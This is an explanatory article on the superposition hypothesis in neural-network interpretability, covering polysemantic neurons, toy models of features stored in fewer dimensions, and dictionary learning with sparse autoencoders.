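# Superposition and the interpretability problems it made it possible to state

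## Neurons, features and the puzzle of neurons with several meanings

Superposition is the hypothesis that an artificial neural network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, by letting the representations of those properties overlap. The idea comes from interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what goes on inside a trained network. Researchers proposed it to explain why many neurons, the smallest working parts of a network, seemed to respond to several unrelated things.

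A neural network is a long calculation that turns input numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph or codes for pieces of text, into output numbers, such as the probability that the photograph shows a beagle. The constants in the calculation are called *weights*. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets them by adjusting them many times, making the output slightly less wrong each time. Engineers can therefore read every number in a network without knowing what most of them are for.

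A *neuron* is one small step in the calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation, and the neuron "fires" when its activation is large.

Today's chatbots run on a kind of network called a transformer, which cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each one, called the *residual stream*. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe this stream as the sum of the token's starting vector and the output of every layer so far. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. Attention layers move information from one token to another. *MLP layers* (short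 for multilayer perceptron, also called feed-forward layers) work on each token separately and contain the neurons. If x is the stream, an MLP layer computes the activations a = f(W_in·x + b), where f is the nonlinear function and b is a list of constants, and then adds W_out·a to x. So every neuron has incoming weights, which determine when it fires, and outgoing weights, which determine what it adds to the stream when it does.

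The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. An *activation vector* is the list of numbers a network holds at one point for one token, such as the stream itself or the activations of all the neurons in one layer. A list of n numbers is also an arrow in n-dimensional space, and almost every argument about superposition relies on that geometric picture.

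### Why researchers wanted neurons

Explaining a network neuron by neuron was an obvious approach, because neuroscientists had studied brains that way for about a century. They had found cells in the frog's retina that respond to small moving specks and cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Artificial networks add a mathematical reason. The residual stream has no preferred axes. If one rotated every vector in it, and rotated the weights that read from it and write to it to match, the model would behave identically, so there is no particular reason for the seventeenth number in the stream to mean anything. But the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation there would change the result. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls axes of this kind a *privileged basis*. A privileged basis makes what a network represents more likely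 to line up with single neurons, but does not guarantee it.

In this terminology, a network represents *features*, which are properties of the input, such as a curve in a picture or the fact that a sentence is in French. This definition is loose, which causes problems later.

Knowing what individual neurons respond to is most useful because it lets you interpret the weights that connect them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied these connections in InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons. InceptionV1 has an older design than the transformer and applies each neuron at every position in the image, but its neurons do the same sort of sum. The incoming weights of one car-detecting neuron showed that it responded to windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. The paper called such a group of connected features a *circuit*.

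The researchers' best case was a family of curve detectors, each tuned to one orientation. Images that strongly excited one of these neurons reliably contained curves at the expected angle. When the researchers rotated such an image, the neuron's activation gradually fell and the detector for the next orientation became active. They also set the weights by hand, based on their understanding of the algorithm, and the result largely mimicked the original detectors. If all 10,000 neurons had been like this, explaining the network would have been a large but fairly routine job.

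### The cat, the car and the dogs

Some neurons, however, responded to several different things. One of them, labelled 4e:55, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. These might have shared some feature, such as a shiny roundness, so the researchers checked using feature visualization, which adjusts an image step by step until it excites a neuron as strongly as possible. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it made the neuron fire. The images for 4e:55 showed cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common element.

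Neurons with several meanings make the connections between them hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that when a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations that nobody can consider separately.

The other half of the puzzle concerned the car detector. In the next layer, the car feature appeared to spread over a number of neurons that mostly detected other things, especially dogs. This was surprising because one might expect that layer to have a car neuron too, probably a better one. InceptionV1 has many dog neurons because its task includes telling about a hundred breeds apart. "Zoom In" argued that the finding ruled out one explanation, that detecting cars and detecting dogs are so entangled that no network could separate them, because InceptionV1 had separated them one layer earlier and then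 mixed them again.

They called the phenomenon *superposition*, and guessed at its purpose: sharing neurons saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely turn up in the same place, a later layer can still work out which of the two was present, so the network gets an extra feature without paying for an extra neuron. The mixing itself they read off the weights. The motive was a conjecture, and they put it forward as one. (Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, has since proposed a different reading of this evidence.)

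### An observation and one explanation of it

*Polysemanticity* is the observation that one neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Superposition is a hypothesis about why this happens. People often conflate the two. For example, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes polysemanticity as a consequence of superposition in its list of definitions.

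That assumption is the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that a feature is a direction in the space of activation vectors. A feature's strength is the length along its direction, and when several features are present, the network adds their vectors. With directions W₁, W₂, … and strengths x₁, x₂, …, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. A famous example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The features can be complicated functions of the input, as long as the activation vector is a linear function of the features. A neuron with one clear meaning is a special case, in which the feature's direction lies along that neuron's axis.

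There is a decent argument for expecting features to be represented linearly. A neuron first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, which picks out one direction, so the next layer can use a linearly represented feature in a single step. It is less clear how far the hypothesis extends. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, separate the weak claim that some concepts are linear from the strong claim that all of them are, and report counterexamples to the strong claim in some models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) also loosened the definition to depend on whether features add and scale in the way described, so a feature that needs a plane or a curved surface instead of a single line could still qualify.

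Superposition combines the linear format with the claim that there are more features than dimensions. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must take part in representing several of them, which makes those neurons polysemantic. But polysemanticity does not imply superposition, because a neuron can look polysemantic for at least three other reasons.

Rotation is the simplest way for neurons to have several meanings. If a layer has two neurons and two features, each along one neuron's axis, turning both feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so turning them back recovers each feature exactly, with no interference from the other. Elhage and colleagues note that in a layer of any size, every neuron can help represent every input as long as there are no more features than dimensions.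 A network might end up like this for ordinary reasons, despite its privileged basis. For example, it may have to multiply two numbers x and y. Since (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy, a layer of ReLU neurons can approximate the two squares and subtract. A researcher who varies x and y one at a time will find a neuron that fires when either is large, and may well record it as having two unrelated meanings, although the layer has enough dimensions to represent both numbers without superposition.

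Features might also not be directions. Under the linear hypothesis, doubling an activation vector gives more of the same features. Researchers at Conjecture scaled the activations of one InceptionV1 layer and found that the responses of later layers changed in kind, not just in strength. If meaning depends on length as well as direction, then a neuron, which is one fixed axis, will appear to have several meanings no matter how few features there are.

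In the third case, a network that has to memorise a long arbitrary list could number the entries and store the numbers in binary. The neuron for the last digit would then fire on every odd-numbered entry, even though those entries may have nothing in common, so it would not represent a feature in the everyday sense. Whether this case falls outside superposition depends on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues discuss a binary code in which four neurons stand for sixteen items, which they class as an extreme form of superposition that works only if the items never occur together. That classification treats each item as a feature. If the features are instead the four binary digits, each has its own neuron and there is no superposition.

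If a layer has fewer features than dimensions and represents them at right angles, some rotation will give each feature its own axis, and the task is to find that rotation. No such rotation exists if the layer has more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic units also appear in models with more capacity than they need, and that no one has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained network comes from superposition and how much from other causes.

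### What would count as an answer

In this report, a question about networks is a *statable problem* if the people arguing about it agree on what its main term means, have a quantity they can measure, and can say in advance which result would answer it. An *enabling concept* turns a vague question into a statable problem.

A question about the board game Othello comes close to passing all three tests. Researchers had trained a transformer to predict moves in Othello games, and then trained probes, small classifiers that try to read some property off a network's activations. A probe with a nonlinear layer could recover which squares were black, white or empty, but a linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, could not. This seemed to count against the linear representation hypothesis. Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models*, suggested that the board might be linear in terms of some other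 set of features, and Neel Nanda, then an independent researcher, found that it was. The model plays both sides, and it represents a square as holding "my colour" or "the opponent's colour". With those labels a linear probe worked, and editing the activations along the probe's directions led the model to play moves that were legal on the edited board. The question therefore had an agreed term (linear), a number (the probe's accuracy) and a result that could go either way. However, a failure would not have fully settled it, since someone could always propose another set of features.

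Before 2022, researchers asked "What does this neuron mean?" without a clear definition of "mean". The question was nearly well defined for a curve detector, because "curve" is clear enough and one can plot the neuron's response against the angle. It was not for 4e:55, or for neurons in general. *Zoom In* defines a feature as any function of the input that yields a single number, so every neuron has a meaning by definition. It defines a *meaningful* feature as one that responds to a property somebody can articulate, so the answer depends on who is looking. For example, a neuron that tracks entropy would respond both when a gas gets warmer and when two gases mix, and it would seem polysemantic to anyone who had never studied thermodynamics. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues were still weighing three definitions of "feature". Calling any function of the input a feature would include mixtures such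 as "cat plus car". Restricting the word to concepts that people understand would exclude anything a protein-folding network had discovered that biologists had not. They leaned towards a third definition, a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, but admitted that it was slightly circular.

Researchers also had no agreed quantity to measure. Olah and colleagues describe a field that had not agreed on what to study, how to study it or how to judge results. Some people wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies. They quote the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow: "For interpretability, I don't think we even have the right definitions." In practice, researchers collected the inputs that activated a neuron most strongly and described what those inputs had in common.

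That procedure also fails the last test, because it gives much the same result whether or not there is anything to find. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), cited by Shi and colleagues, reported that the top examples for random directions form coherent patterns about as often as the top examples for trained neurons do. Shone and Dunlap (2026) note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that the same work found that the explanation of a neuron changes with the dataset searched for examples. A coherent description was therefore weak evidence that a neuron had that meaning, and an incoherent one was hardly evidence that it didn't have some other meaning. If a different set of photographs had turned up a fourth kind of image that excited 4e:55, researchers would have added it to "cat faces, car fronts and cat legs" rather than concluding that the description was wrong.

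## Superposition: how a network can store more features than it has dimensions

Researchers could not check their description of neuron 4e:55 because nobody had a list of the features that InceptionV1 represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training very small networks on artificial data whose features they had invented. They could then see in the weights how each network stored those features.

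### The toy model

Each input is a list x of n numbers, one per feature, and x_i is the strength of feature i. With probability S, the *sparsity*, the feature is absent and x_i is zero. Otherwise x_i is a random number between 0 and 1. Real features seem to be sparse too. For example, most patches of a photograph contain no dog's head, and most tokens have nothing to do with Martin Luther King. Each feature also has an importance I_i, because some features help with a task much more than others.

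The network has to pass these n numbers through a layer with only m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then reconstruct them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column W_i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, so h is the sum of the directions of the active features, as the linear representation hypothesis requires. To read feature i back, the network takes the dot product of h with W_i (multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results), adds a constant b_i, called the bias, and applies the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss Σ I_i(x_i − x′_i)², the sum of the squared errors on the features, each weighted by that feature's importance I_i.

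Before the bias and the ReLU, the reading for feature i is

x_i‖W_i‖² + Σ_{j≠i} x_j(W_i·W_j).

The first term is the feature's own signal. The sum is *interference*, the false signal that other active features cause because their directions overlap with W_i. Perpendicular directions have a dot product of zero and don't interfere. But an m-dimensional space has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that stores more than m features will have some interference.

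Whether this is worth it depends on the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version without one, and for that version the loss behaves roughly like

Σ I_i(1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j(W_i·W_j)².

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. In this linear version, overlap always increases the second sum by more than an extra feature reduces the first, so the network stores the m most important features at right angles and drops the rest, however sparse they are.

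The ReLU can prevent interference from causing errors. Suppose only one feature is active. If it pushes the reading of another feature below zero, the ReLU sets that reading to zero, which is correct because the other feature is inactive. If it pushes the reading slightly above zero, a small negative bias can cancel the push. Interference starts to cause errors when several features are active at once, which happens less often when features are sparser.

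### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest example, two features share a single number. Setting W = [1, −1] gives h = x₁ − x₂, and the network recovers the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Both readings are correct as long as at most one feature is active. If both are active at equal strength, they cancel and both readings are zero.

Shi and colleagues calculate the error for two features that are either 0 or 1 and are active independently with probability p. Sharing the dimension gives an average squared error of 2p², while storing one feature and always reading the other as absent gives an error of p. Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below one half, and for features that occur 1% of the time its error is fifty times smaller. This advantage depends on the ReLU, because the best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features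 are. A linear probe can therefore score badly on a feature that the network stores and that a slightly different readout would recover almost perfectly.

Elhage and colleagues mapped this case by training ten networks at each combination of sparsity and relative importance. Each network dropped the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored it opposite the first feature. The researchers then calculated the loss of each arrangement directly. As the features become sparser, the loss curves cross, so the best arrangement switches abruptly. They call this a *phase change*, by analogy with water freezing.

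The switch is sharper in some places than in others. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, who replicated the experiment, exactly solved the version without biases and found a fourth arrangement, with both weights near 0.71, when the features are dense and both are important. He also found that part of the apparent boundary is a gradual change. Redwood Research, which also replicated the results, reported that the map looks quite different with other activation functions. So the model does have phase changes, but their positions depend on details that were not chosen to be realistic.

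### Five features in two dimensions

The best-known example in the paper has five features and two dimensions. When the features are always present, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, at the corners of a pentagon.

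The pentagon is small enough to check by hand. The features are numbered 1 to 5 around it, and every direction has length 1. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so their dot product is cos 72° = 0.309. All other pairs are 144 degrees apart, with a dot product of −0.809. Every bias is −0.309, which is just enough to cancel the interference from one neighbour.

Suppose feature 1 is active at full strength and the others are absent. Its own reading is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. Its two neighbours read 0.309 − 0.309 = 0. The two remaining features come to −0.809 − 0.309 = −1.118, which the ReLU turns into zero. Only feature 1 has a nonzero reading, but that reading is too low. Lengthening the directions to 1.2 and setting the biases to −0.447 corrects this, so that a single feature at full strength reads 1. The trained pentagons in the paper also have slightly negative biases and longer directions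 to compensate.

Now suppose features 1 and 3, which are not neighbours, are both active. With the original settings, the value for each is 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, so both outputs are zero. Feature 2, which lies between them, has an output of 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309 even though it is inactive.

The result is very different when two neighbours, such as features 1 and 2, are active. The readout for each is 1 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 1 and the others are zero, which is correct. If all five features are active at full strength, their directions add up to zero. The layer then holds the same vector as it does for an empty input, so the two cannot be distinguished by any kind of readout.

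How much these failures matter depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active on about 2% of inputs. If each is active half the time, two or more are active on 81% of inputs. The table below gives the average squared error, summed over the five features, for the three arrangements from the paper. The errors are for features that are equally important and either 0 or 1, the pentagon with the longer directions, and a network that outputs the average value for any feature it drops.

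| How often each feature is active | Two stored, three dropped | Two opposite pairs, one dropped | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The best arrangement moves from the left column to the right as features become rarer, the same order as in the trained networks. For common features, the pentagon is twice as bad as dropping three features.

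The arithmetic also suggests why it matters which features share space. In further experiments, Elhage and colleagues made some features always occur together and others never occur together. Features that occurred together ended up at right angles if there was room and side by side if there wasn't, while features that never occurred together ended up pointing in opposite directions. This fits the earlier guess about why cars and dogs share neurons in InceptionV1.

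Interference can be harmful even when features rarely coincide, because an attacker can make them coincide. By slightly changing many inputs, each in the direction that distorts the network's reading of one important feature, an attacker can produce a large error. Elhage and colleagues tested changes of up to a tenth of the average input's size and found that, as superposition formed, their networks became more than three times as vulnerable.

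### Fractions of a dimension

To see what happens with more features, the researchers trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured how much space each feature had with a quantity they call its *dimensionality*:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j(Ŵ_i·W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. Each member of an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In the pentagon, the squared overlaps with the other four directions add up to 1.5, so each feature scores 1/2.5 = 2/5. The five scores add up to 2, the number of dimensions available.

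The scores, which could take any value between 0 and 1, clustered at a few fractions. Besides 1/2 and 2/5, there were clusters at 2/3 (three features in a triangle), 3/4 (four in a tetrahedron) and 3/8 (eight in a square antiprism, which is a twisted cube). Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons repelling each other arrange themselves on a sphere. A 30-dimensional layer contained many such shapes in perpendicular subspaces, so features in one shape did not interfere with features in another.

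There isn't much reason to expect the features of a large language model to be arranged like this, though it would be very useful if they were. Elhage and colleagues remark that the structure seems "too elegant to be true" and suspect that it partly reflects their setup. Even in the toy model, if one of the five features in a pentagon occurs about 2.5 times less often than the others, the pentagon collapses into two pairs of opposite features and the model drops the rare one. Shi and colleagues report that other loss functions produce larger blocks instead of the small shapes, and that correlated features can form clusters and rings.

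### Why high-dimensional spaces have so much room

Five features can fit in two dimensions only if some of them overlap heavily. Large networks have thousands of dimensions, where many more features than dimensions can fit with only slight overlap between any two.

Suppose directions only have to be nearly perpendicular, with dot products between −0.1 and 0.1. These correspond to angles between about 84 and 96 degrees (Luisto, 2025, *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*). *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) credits Kainen and Kůrková with discovering in 1993 that the number of such directions can grow exponentially with the dimension.

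Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. For example, if a coin toss sets each of a vector's m entries to +1/√m or −1/√m, the vector has length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is a sum of m terms, each equally likely to be +1/m or −1/m. These terms mostly cancel, so the dot product is typically about 1/√m in size, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions.

Large overlaps are extremely rare. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026) gives a short proof along these lines. The probability that two random vectors overlap by more than ε is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). Among n vectors there are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair at all overlaps too much is at most n²e^(−mε²/2). Whenever that number is below 1, some set of n vectors must satisfy the condition. The proof concludes that n directions fit as soon as

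m ≥ 6 ln(2n)/ε².

The number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of directions. For a tolerance of 0.1, about 416 extra dimensions are enough to double the number of directions. At the width of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020 with 12,288 dimensions, the formula guarantees roughly 390 million directions. At 4,096 dimensions, it guarantees only 461, even though 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions fit there. Luisto warns that standard results of this kind are weak below several thousand dimensions, where the true number is larger than the formulas guarantee, and uses simulations for those sizes.

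The formula limits the overlap between pairs of directions, but interference adds up when several features are active, so 390 million is not an estimate of how many features GPT-3 could use. If k features are active at once, an absent feature can pick up a little interference from each. To keep the total below ε in the worst case, each overlap must be below ε/k, so the formula becomes m ≥ 6k² ln(2n)/ε². Ten times as many active features then require a hundred times as many dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that this is close to the best any linear readout can do if it has to work for every combination of k features. The width must grow almost with the square of k, although the total number of features can still be exponential in the width.

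The requirement is milder if the readout may fail on a few combinations of features. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) studied when the toy model's readout, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), correctly identifies which features are active. They proved that, for well-spread directions, it succeeds for every combination of up to about √m active features and for almost all random combinations of up to about m/ln n. With 10,000 dimensions and a million features, these limits are 100 and roughly 700 active features, ignoring constant factors.

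Elhage and colleagues add a further limit. If each feature is active with a fixed probability, adding features also increases the number active at once. Results from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse lists from a few measurements, then imply that the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, m. More features fit per dimension when each feature is rarer. Again ignoring constants, there is room for around 145 per dimension if each occurs once in a thousand inputs, and around 72,000 if each occurs once in a million.

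### Computing with shared neurons

So far the network has only stored features and read them back. A real layer also has to compute new things from them, and Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network could do this with neurons shared between features. They chose the absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Forty neurons can therefore compute the absolute values of twenty features without sharing, but the researchers gave their forty-neuron network a hundred features.

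When the features were dense, every neuron represented a single feature. At a density of 10%, a few neurons represented more than one, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic. At densities in between, the same layer contained both neurons that represented one feature, mostly an important one, and neurons that represented several. Many of the latter had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Such a neuron would seem to represent only one feature to anyone who examined just its strongest activations. Researchers had reported something similar in language models.

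The researchers also traced how some neurons served two features. One neuron might have incoming weights of 2 for feature a and −½ for feature b, with outgoing weights of ½ and 2. When a = 1, the neuron's activation is 2, and it correctly adds 1 to the output for a. But it also adds 4 to the output for b, which is a large error. A second neuron fixes this by pushing the output for b below zero whenever a is positive, and the final ReLU then sets that output to zero. The interference from b to a is only ¼, so the network only needs to correct the interference from a to b.

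Computing with features in superposition is harder than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit that quantifies the gap for one family of tasks, in which the network must work out whether particular pairs of features are both present. A layer of width m can store exponentially many sparse yes-or-no features, but a network of fixed depth and precision that can be set up to do any task in the family can compute only about m²/log m outputs.

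It is also less clear that ordinary training finds such solutions. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. The network appeared to compute in superposition, because its loss was lower than that of a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that this advantage disappeared when they removed an accidental mixing of the features from the task. In a later version without the mixing, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that training on squared error produced a network that handled only half the features. When they trained on the fourth power of the error instead, which penalises large errors much more heavily, the network did learn to share neurons among features, with five to seven neurons per feature and ten to twelve features per neuron. So training can produce computation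 in superposition, but whether it does depends on how heavily the loss weights large errors.

### Avoiding superposition or decoding it

Elhage and colleagues wanted to be able to list all of a network's features. With a complete list, one could make claims about everything the network represents, such as that no feature related to deception plays a part in a certain circuit. If each neuron had one meaning, the neurons would be the list. With superposition, they aren't, and simpler methods also become less reliable. One can't find a feature, subtract its direction and keep searching, because the subtraction also removes part of every feature that overlaps with it.

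The paper describes three ways to deal with this. One is to train networks that have no superposition. In the toy model, this only requires adding a penalty on the total size of the hidden activations, though the loss rises. In a language model the loss could rise severely, because so much of the information it stores is rare. The researchers point out that such models store information about people with only modest public profiles, themselves included, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. They saw some hope in mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few blocks of neurons on each token and can therefore have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. They predicted that such models would have less superposition. Shi and colleagues could not find a direct test of that prediction.

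Another way is to leave the network alone and find its feature directions afterwards. This doesn't hurt performance, but nobody knows in advance how many directions to look for, and the search is enormous. The paper describes a hypothetical table of activations, with millions of neurons along one side and billions of tokens along the other, and a search for perhaps a thousand times as many directions as there are neurons. The last option is to compromise by training the network to have somewhat less superposition, so that the search is easier.

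Most later work took the second route, using sparse autoencoders. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) treats this history as a model for how theory can lead to practical methods. It calls the toy network a "model organism" for superposition, like the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

### What the toy model made measurable

In the toy model, vague questions about what a network represents have numerical answers that can be computed from W. The length of W_i shows whether the network stores feature i, and is close to 1 if so and close to 0 if not. The sum of the squared lengths is approximately the number of stored features. The sum of (Ŵ_i·W_j)² over all other features j measures how much they can interfere with feature i, and a value of 1 or more means that some group of them can activate its direction as strongly as feature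 i itself. Elhage and colleagues call superposition the "ground truth" of this model, not only a convenient way of describing it.

Researchers can now state the same questions clearly for a real network: which directions it uses for features, how many there are, and how much they interfere. Answering them requires a matrix W, which nobody has for a real network. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that the toy model's measurements depend on this matrix, and that their values change when all the weights are multiplied by a constant.

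The experiments also assumed answers to open questions about large models. The features existed before training, and each was a single number. In most of the experiments, they were independent of each other and equally sparse. The loss rewarded the network for reconstructing every feature, whereas a language model is trained to predict the next token and needs a feature only to the extent that it helps with that prediction. If a large model's features were dense, or if it needed fewer features than it has dimensions, the same theory would predict no superposition.

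The paper's evidence for superposition in real networks was indirect. Clean and polysemantic neurons often occur in the same layer, as in the toy model. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth, which makes sense if later layers detect rarer things. Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are especially polysemantic, perhaps because that layer separates rare cases such as "die" in English, German and Dutch. These observations fit superposition but don't rule out the other causes of polysemanticity. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to large models, but were much less confident that the geometry would. They also noted that the field still lacked a statistical test for superposition.

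Direct measurements of a network's vectors don't settle the matter either. Luisto calculated the overlaps between token embeddings, the vectors with which a language model starts processing each token, in thirteen models. The average ranged from 0.02 to 0.53, and in the smallest version of GPT-2 it was 0.27, which is far from perpendicular. But superposition predicts only that features are nearly perpendicular, not that token embeddings are. The embeddings of "cat" and "dog" may overlap because both contain a feature for animals, or because unrelated features interfere, and one can't tell which without knowing the features.

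## Recovering the stored features: dictionary learning and its target

To decode superposition in a trained network, researchers have to find the feature directions using only the activation vectors. They could use an existing method, *dictionary learning*, which is about twenty years older than the transformer. It searches for a set of directions, called a dictionary, such that each data point is approximately a sum of only a few of them.

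### Sparse coding before superposition

In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field used the idea to explain why certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges. They learned a dictionary for patches of natural images, and its directions resembled the edges that excite those cells. The principle is called sparse coding, which Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* as representing many signals by activating a few elements at a time.

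In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) applied sparse coding to word embeddings and already used the word "superposition". An embedding gives each word one vector, even if the word has several senses. "Tie", for example, can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. They argued that the vector for "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have if each were a separate word, with more weight on the more frequent senses.

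To test this, they took pairs of unrelated words and replaced every occurrence of either word in each pair with a single made-up word. They then trained a vector for the made-up word and measured its cosine similarity to the predicted mixture. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after rescaling both to length 1, so 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The similarity was about 0.9 with ten pairs and still above 0.7 with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary.

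Recovering the senses from the mixture is harder, because one can write a vector as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues therefore looked for a single dictionary of directions that would serve every word, with at most five directions per word. The word vectors had 300 dimensions. They settled on about 2,000 directions because, at that size, repeated runs from different random starting points found largely the same ones. The directions for "tie" included one near "trousers" and "blouse", one near "scoreline" and "goalless", and one near "wires" and "cables". Another was near "soprano" and "baritone", which looks like a mistake of the kind they say the algorithm often makes in the last direction or two.

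Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), including Olshausen, applied the method to a transformer in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They learned a single dictionary for all twelve layers of BERT, a Google language model with 768-dimensional vectors. One direction picked out "left" as a verb ("he left the house"). In the input layer it responded to every sense of the word, but by the fourth layer it responded almost only to the verb. A classifier using only the strength of this direction distinguished the verb from other uses slightly better than a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech (F1 scores of 96.5 and 96.3). They also found a direction nobody had been looking for, which responded to converted units, as in "56 inches (140 cm)". Finding such unexpected directions was their main argument for the method, because a probe can only confirm that a model represents something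 the researcher has already thought of.

### What the hypothesis added

Recovering features from superposition uses the same mathematics as earlier work on word vectors. The sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … from the linear representation hypothesis has the same form as the sums that Arora and colleagues fitted to word vectors. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) call the two problems mathematically identical in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic study that made dictionary learning popular in interpretability.

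The superposition hypothesis gave researchers a reason to want dictionaries with more directions than the network has dimensions. If a network stores more features than it has dimensions, a smaller dictionary has to leave some out or blend them together. Arora and colleagues had found their number of directions by experiment. Yun and colleagues wrote that such dictionaries typically have more directions than dimensions, but Bricken and colleagues describe the one Yun's group learned as having fewer. The hypothesis also gives a reason to look for sums of only a few directions, since superposition depends on sparse features.

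The superposition hypothesis also gave dictionary learning a target. It holds that the network itself writes and reads particular directions, so a dictionary can be wrong about the network even if it reproduces every activation vector perfectly. The directions that Arora and colleagues found summarise which words occur together in a body of text, and Yun and colleagues offered theirs as a visualization tool. For those purposes, there was little reason to call either of two dictionaries wrong if they described the vectors equally well.

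Long before 2022, it seems the problem could already be stated in mathematics, and mostly for word vectors too. Arora and colleagues had a defined objective and a number to measure, and in their test with merged words they knew the right answer. Gribonval and Schnass in 2010 and Spielman and colleagues in 2012, among others, had proved theorems about when an algorithm finds the true dictionary. But those theorems assume that the data came from a true dictionary, and before *Toy Models* there was much less reason to assume this about a layer of a neural network. *Toy Models* provided a reason, along with small networks in which one could look up the answer. For a large network, the existence of a true dictionary is still a hypothesis, so superposition made it clear what a correct answer would be but didn't provide a way to check one.

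### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken and colleagues had first tried to train networks without superposition. Even when they allowed only one neuron in the layer to be active at a time, which makes superposition impossible, the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of a single neuron that is either on or off and four features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature, it identifies the next token when it is on but leaves three possible tokens when it is off, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two features, it always leaves two possible tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training to predict text therefore favors the polysemantic neuron.

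So they turned to finding directions in a finished network, using a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). This is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few learned directions. Its encoder calculates how strongly each direction is present:

f_i = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)_i

Its decoder adds the directions back together:

x̂ = b_d + Σ f_i d_i

The units f_i are called *latents*, and there are usually many more of them than x has dimensions. Each latent has a direction d_i of length 1, and b_d and b_e are constants. Training adjusts all of these to reduce

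‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i.

The first term is the squared size of the *reconstruction error*, x − x̂. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active latents. The aim is to limit the number of active latents, whose average is called *L0*, but that number jumps when a latent switches on or off, so it provides no gradient for training. The directions need a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every f_i and doubling every d_i.

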